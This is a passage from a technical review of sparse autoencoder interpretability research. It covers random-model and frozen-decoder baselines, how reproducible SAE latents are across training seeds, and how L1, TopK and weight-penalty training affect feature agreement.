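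High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the noise control had high entropy throughout, with latents that fired on many different tokens in no pattern a description could capture. The trained Pythia-6.9B differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning they fired on many different tokens that fitted one description.

### How an untrained network can produce a sparse code

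Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores of random models, and leave open which matters more. One is that text is already sparse at the model's input and random layers preserve this. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code, then multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the code $z$ the same, so an SAE could find as sparse a code after the layer as before it.

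The other explanation is that random layers make activations easier to describe with a sparse code. The researchers tested this by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data like Conjecture's and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At equal explained variance, the codes for the synthetic data were much sparser than those for the noise, as the argument from sparsity would predict. But after both kinds of data passed through a small untrained network, the codes for the synthetic data were only slightly sparser.

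An untrained network can apparently turn noise into activations that have fairly sparse codes. This weakens the case for judging an L1 SAE by how few latents it needs for a given reconstruction quality. It also makes plain Gaussian noise too easy a baseline for the SAE's L0. A fairer control would use activations from a randomly initialised copy of the same model.

The result was different for board games. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and others in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Whether a knight stands on a given square also depends on the moves so far, so latents that each respond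 to one token would not be enough to represent it.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
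- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder templates stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.

The soft-frozen baseline came from the observation that, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, although most of its directions had hardly moved by then. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

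In the paper's abstract, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. The three baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| SAE of Korznikov and colleagues | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
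|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

All four SAEs have the same activity rate, 0.22%. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. The interpretability figure probably belongs to the soft-frozen decoder too, though the main text gives its score as 0.88. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder was much worse at editing, and on single-latent probing the soft-frozen decoder's lead over guessing (0.5) was more than a quarter smaller than the trained SAE's.

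The abstract's word "match" is therefore too strong. Across both models, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and all the baselines, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly higher on single-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs per SAE, some of the other gaps may be real but too small to detect.

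The editing scores are even harder to interpret outside layer 12 of Gemma. In layer 19 and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that changes nothing can score up to 0.5, so a baseline can hardly do much worse. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

The baseline decoders also contain some information about the activations. For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can turn a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature towards it until their cosine is 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically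 have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly random directions. But a latent that reaches a cosine of 0.6 has learned a good deal about its feature. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine from 0.6 to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, while single-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

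A more basic limitation is that interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely. Only the frozen-encoder baseline removes most of this learning, and about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. The experiments are good evidence that these scores measure little about whether the dictionary directions are right, but much weaker evidence that a code with random firing patterns would look as interpretable as a learned one.

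The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.638 is well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since almost any concept will correlate with some of its tens of thousands of latents. They also consider the objection that SAEs might represent a concept with a group of latents instead of a single one. Probing with five latents partly tests this, and in those probes the trained SAEs beat their best baseline in all six combinations of layer and design, by 3.0% to 7.9%.

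There is less evidence on ReLU SAEs, because the detailed results cover frozen versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with fully trained ReLU SAEs mainly as a reference. Soft-frozen versions of these newer designs explained about as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs and preserved the language model's predictions about as well or better. This comparison changes the design and freezes the decoder at the same time, so it doesn't show how much an L1 SAE gains from learning its own dictionary.

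Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones on CLIP, an image-text model, by looking at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

### Training again from a different start

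If an SAE finds the features that a language model really has, retraining it from different random weights should recover them. Bricken and colleagues tested a version of this with L1 SAEs on two separately trained one-layer models. For each latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Because the language models differed too, some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them.

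In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same language model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder templates and once for the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched the same two latents and both cosines were at least 0.7.

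Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Chance can't explain this much agreement, since two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But most of each dictionary depended on the seed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

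Latents that appeared in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words, often in other languages. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features.

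Two SAEs agreed less when more latents were active at once, and also when the dictionary was wider. Lowering the activity rate by reducing $k$ therefore went with more agreement, while lowering it by adding latents went with less. Within a dictionary, the latents that fired least often were the least likely to have counterparts, although many unmatched latents fired more often than the ones found in every run.

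### L1 penalties, weight penalties and more data

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that repeated training produced more similar dictionaries with an L1 loss, for both ReLU and gated SAEs, than with TopK, even when they controlled for sparsity. Earlier studies they cite found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, though those dictionaries were smaller.

They suggest that TopK training has more trouble with local optima because small changes can abruptly switch latents on or off. The L1 penalty may also help by favoring one code over others that are equally accurate, as it seems to have done in Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs.

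An L1 penalty doesn't always make separate training runs learn the same features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained L1 SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits. The dictionary directions had unit length, and the encoders started as copies of their decoders. About 48% of latents had a dictionary direction that closely matched one from another run, but only 1.7% also met the stricter test, which requires the encoder templates to match. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights raised the share that met the stricter test to 22.5% of live latents.

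In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the same penalty raised the share of live latents that met the strict test from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left most of the dictionary's latents dead. With 40 active latents, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the activity rate among them rose from 0.24% to 2.4%. At those percentages, the number of latents that met the test rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in their share.

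Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. The text moved towards the latent's description in 13.0% of trials with the weight penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures exclude latents with no valid description (115 out of 300 with the penalty and none without it). Counting those as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

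More training data also made latents more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same two pairings as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE of Ghosh and colleagues | Training tokens | Both pairings pick the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
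|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

L1 training again gave the more reproducible dictionary, especially with little data. Benchmark scores levelled off much sooner than reproducibility. Reconstruction was very close to the reference by 25 million tokens, and most other scores showed no consistent trend. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, the RAVEL score was 0.657 after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million. An SAE can therefore score as well as the reference even when most of its latents have no close match in the reference.

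Having the same partner in both pairings is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature if the cosines are low. In one ReLU example with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other), which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. Shared starting weights make the dictionaries more likely to agree, particularly if directions stay close to their initial values for much of training. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

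### What agreement between runs can establish

Synthetic data allow a direct comparison between agreement across runs and accuracy, because the true features are known. Wang and colleagues trained ten SAEs of each design on data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time. They measured the average cosine between matched directions, both for pairs of runs and between each run and the true features. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka design by strictly ordering the latents.

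| SAE of Wang and colleagues | Agreement between runs | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The TopK runs agreed with each other more than the Matryoshka runs did, but were slightly further from the true directions. If two directions each have a cosine of $c$ with the true one and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them should be about $c^2$. For the ordered SAE this gives 0.66, almost exactly the agreement Wang and colleagues found. For TopK it gives only 0.23, far below the actual 0.572, so the TopK runs probably shared many of their errors.

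Training runs are likely to share errors because they all minimise the same loss, which is biased towards absorption and combination latents. Agreement between runs may also reflect the text more than the language model. The single-token latents of a randomly initialised model could well reappear from seed to seed, because each token keeps the same embedding. Reproducibility tests therefore need a random-model baseline as much as interpretability scores do.

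Disagreement between runs can also have more than one explanation. If a model has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs can each find real features and still differ. Two runs can also describe the same part of activation space with different directions, as with the rotated axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Ghosh and colleagues summarise its results as showing that the unstable latents cluster in low-dimensional spaces that reappear across runs, though the individual directions within them do not.
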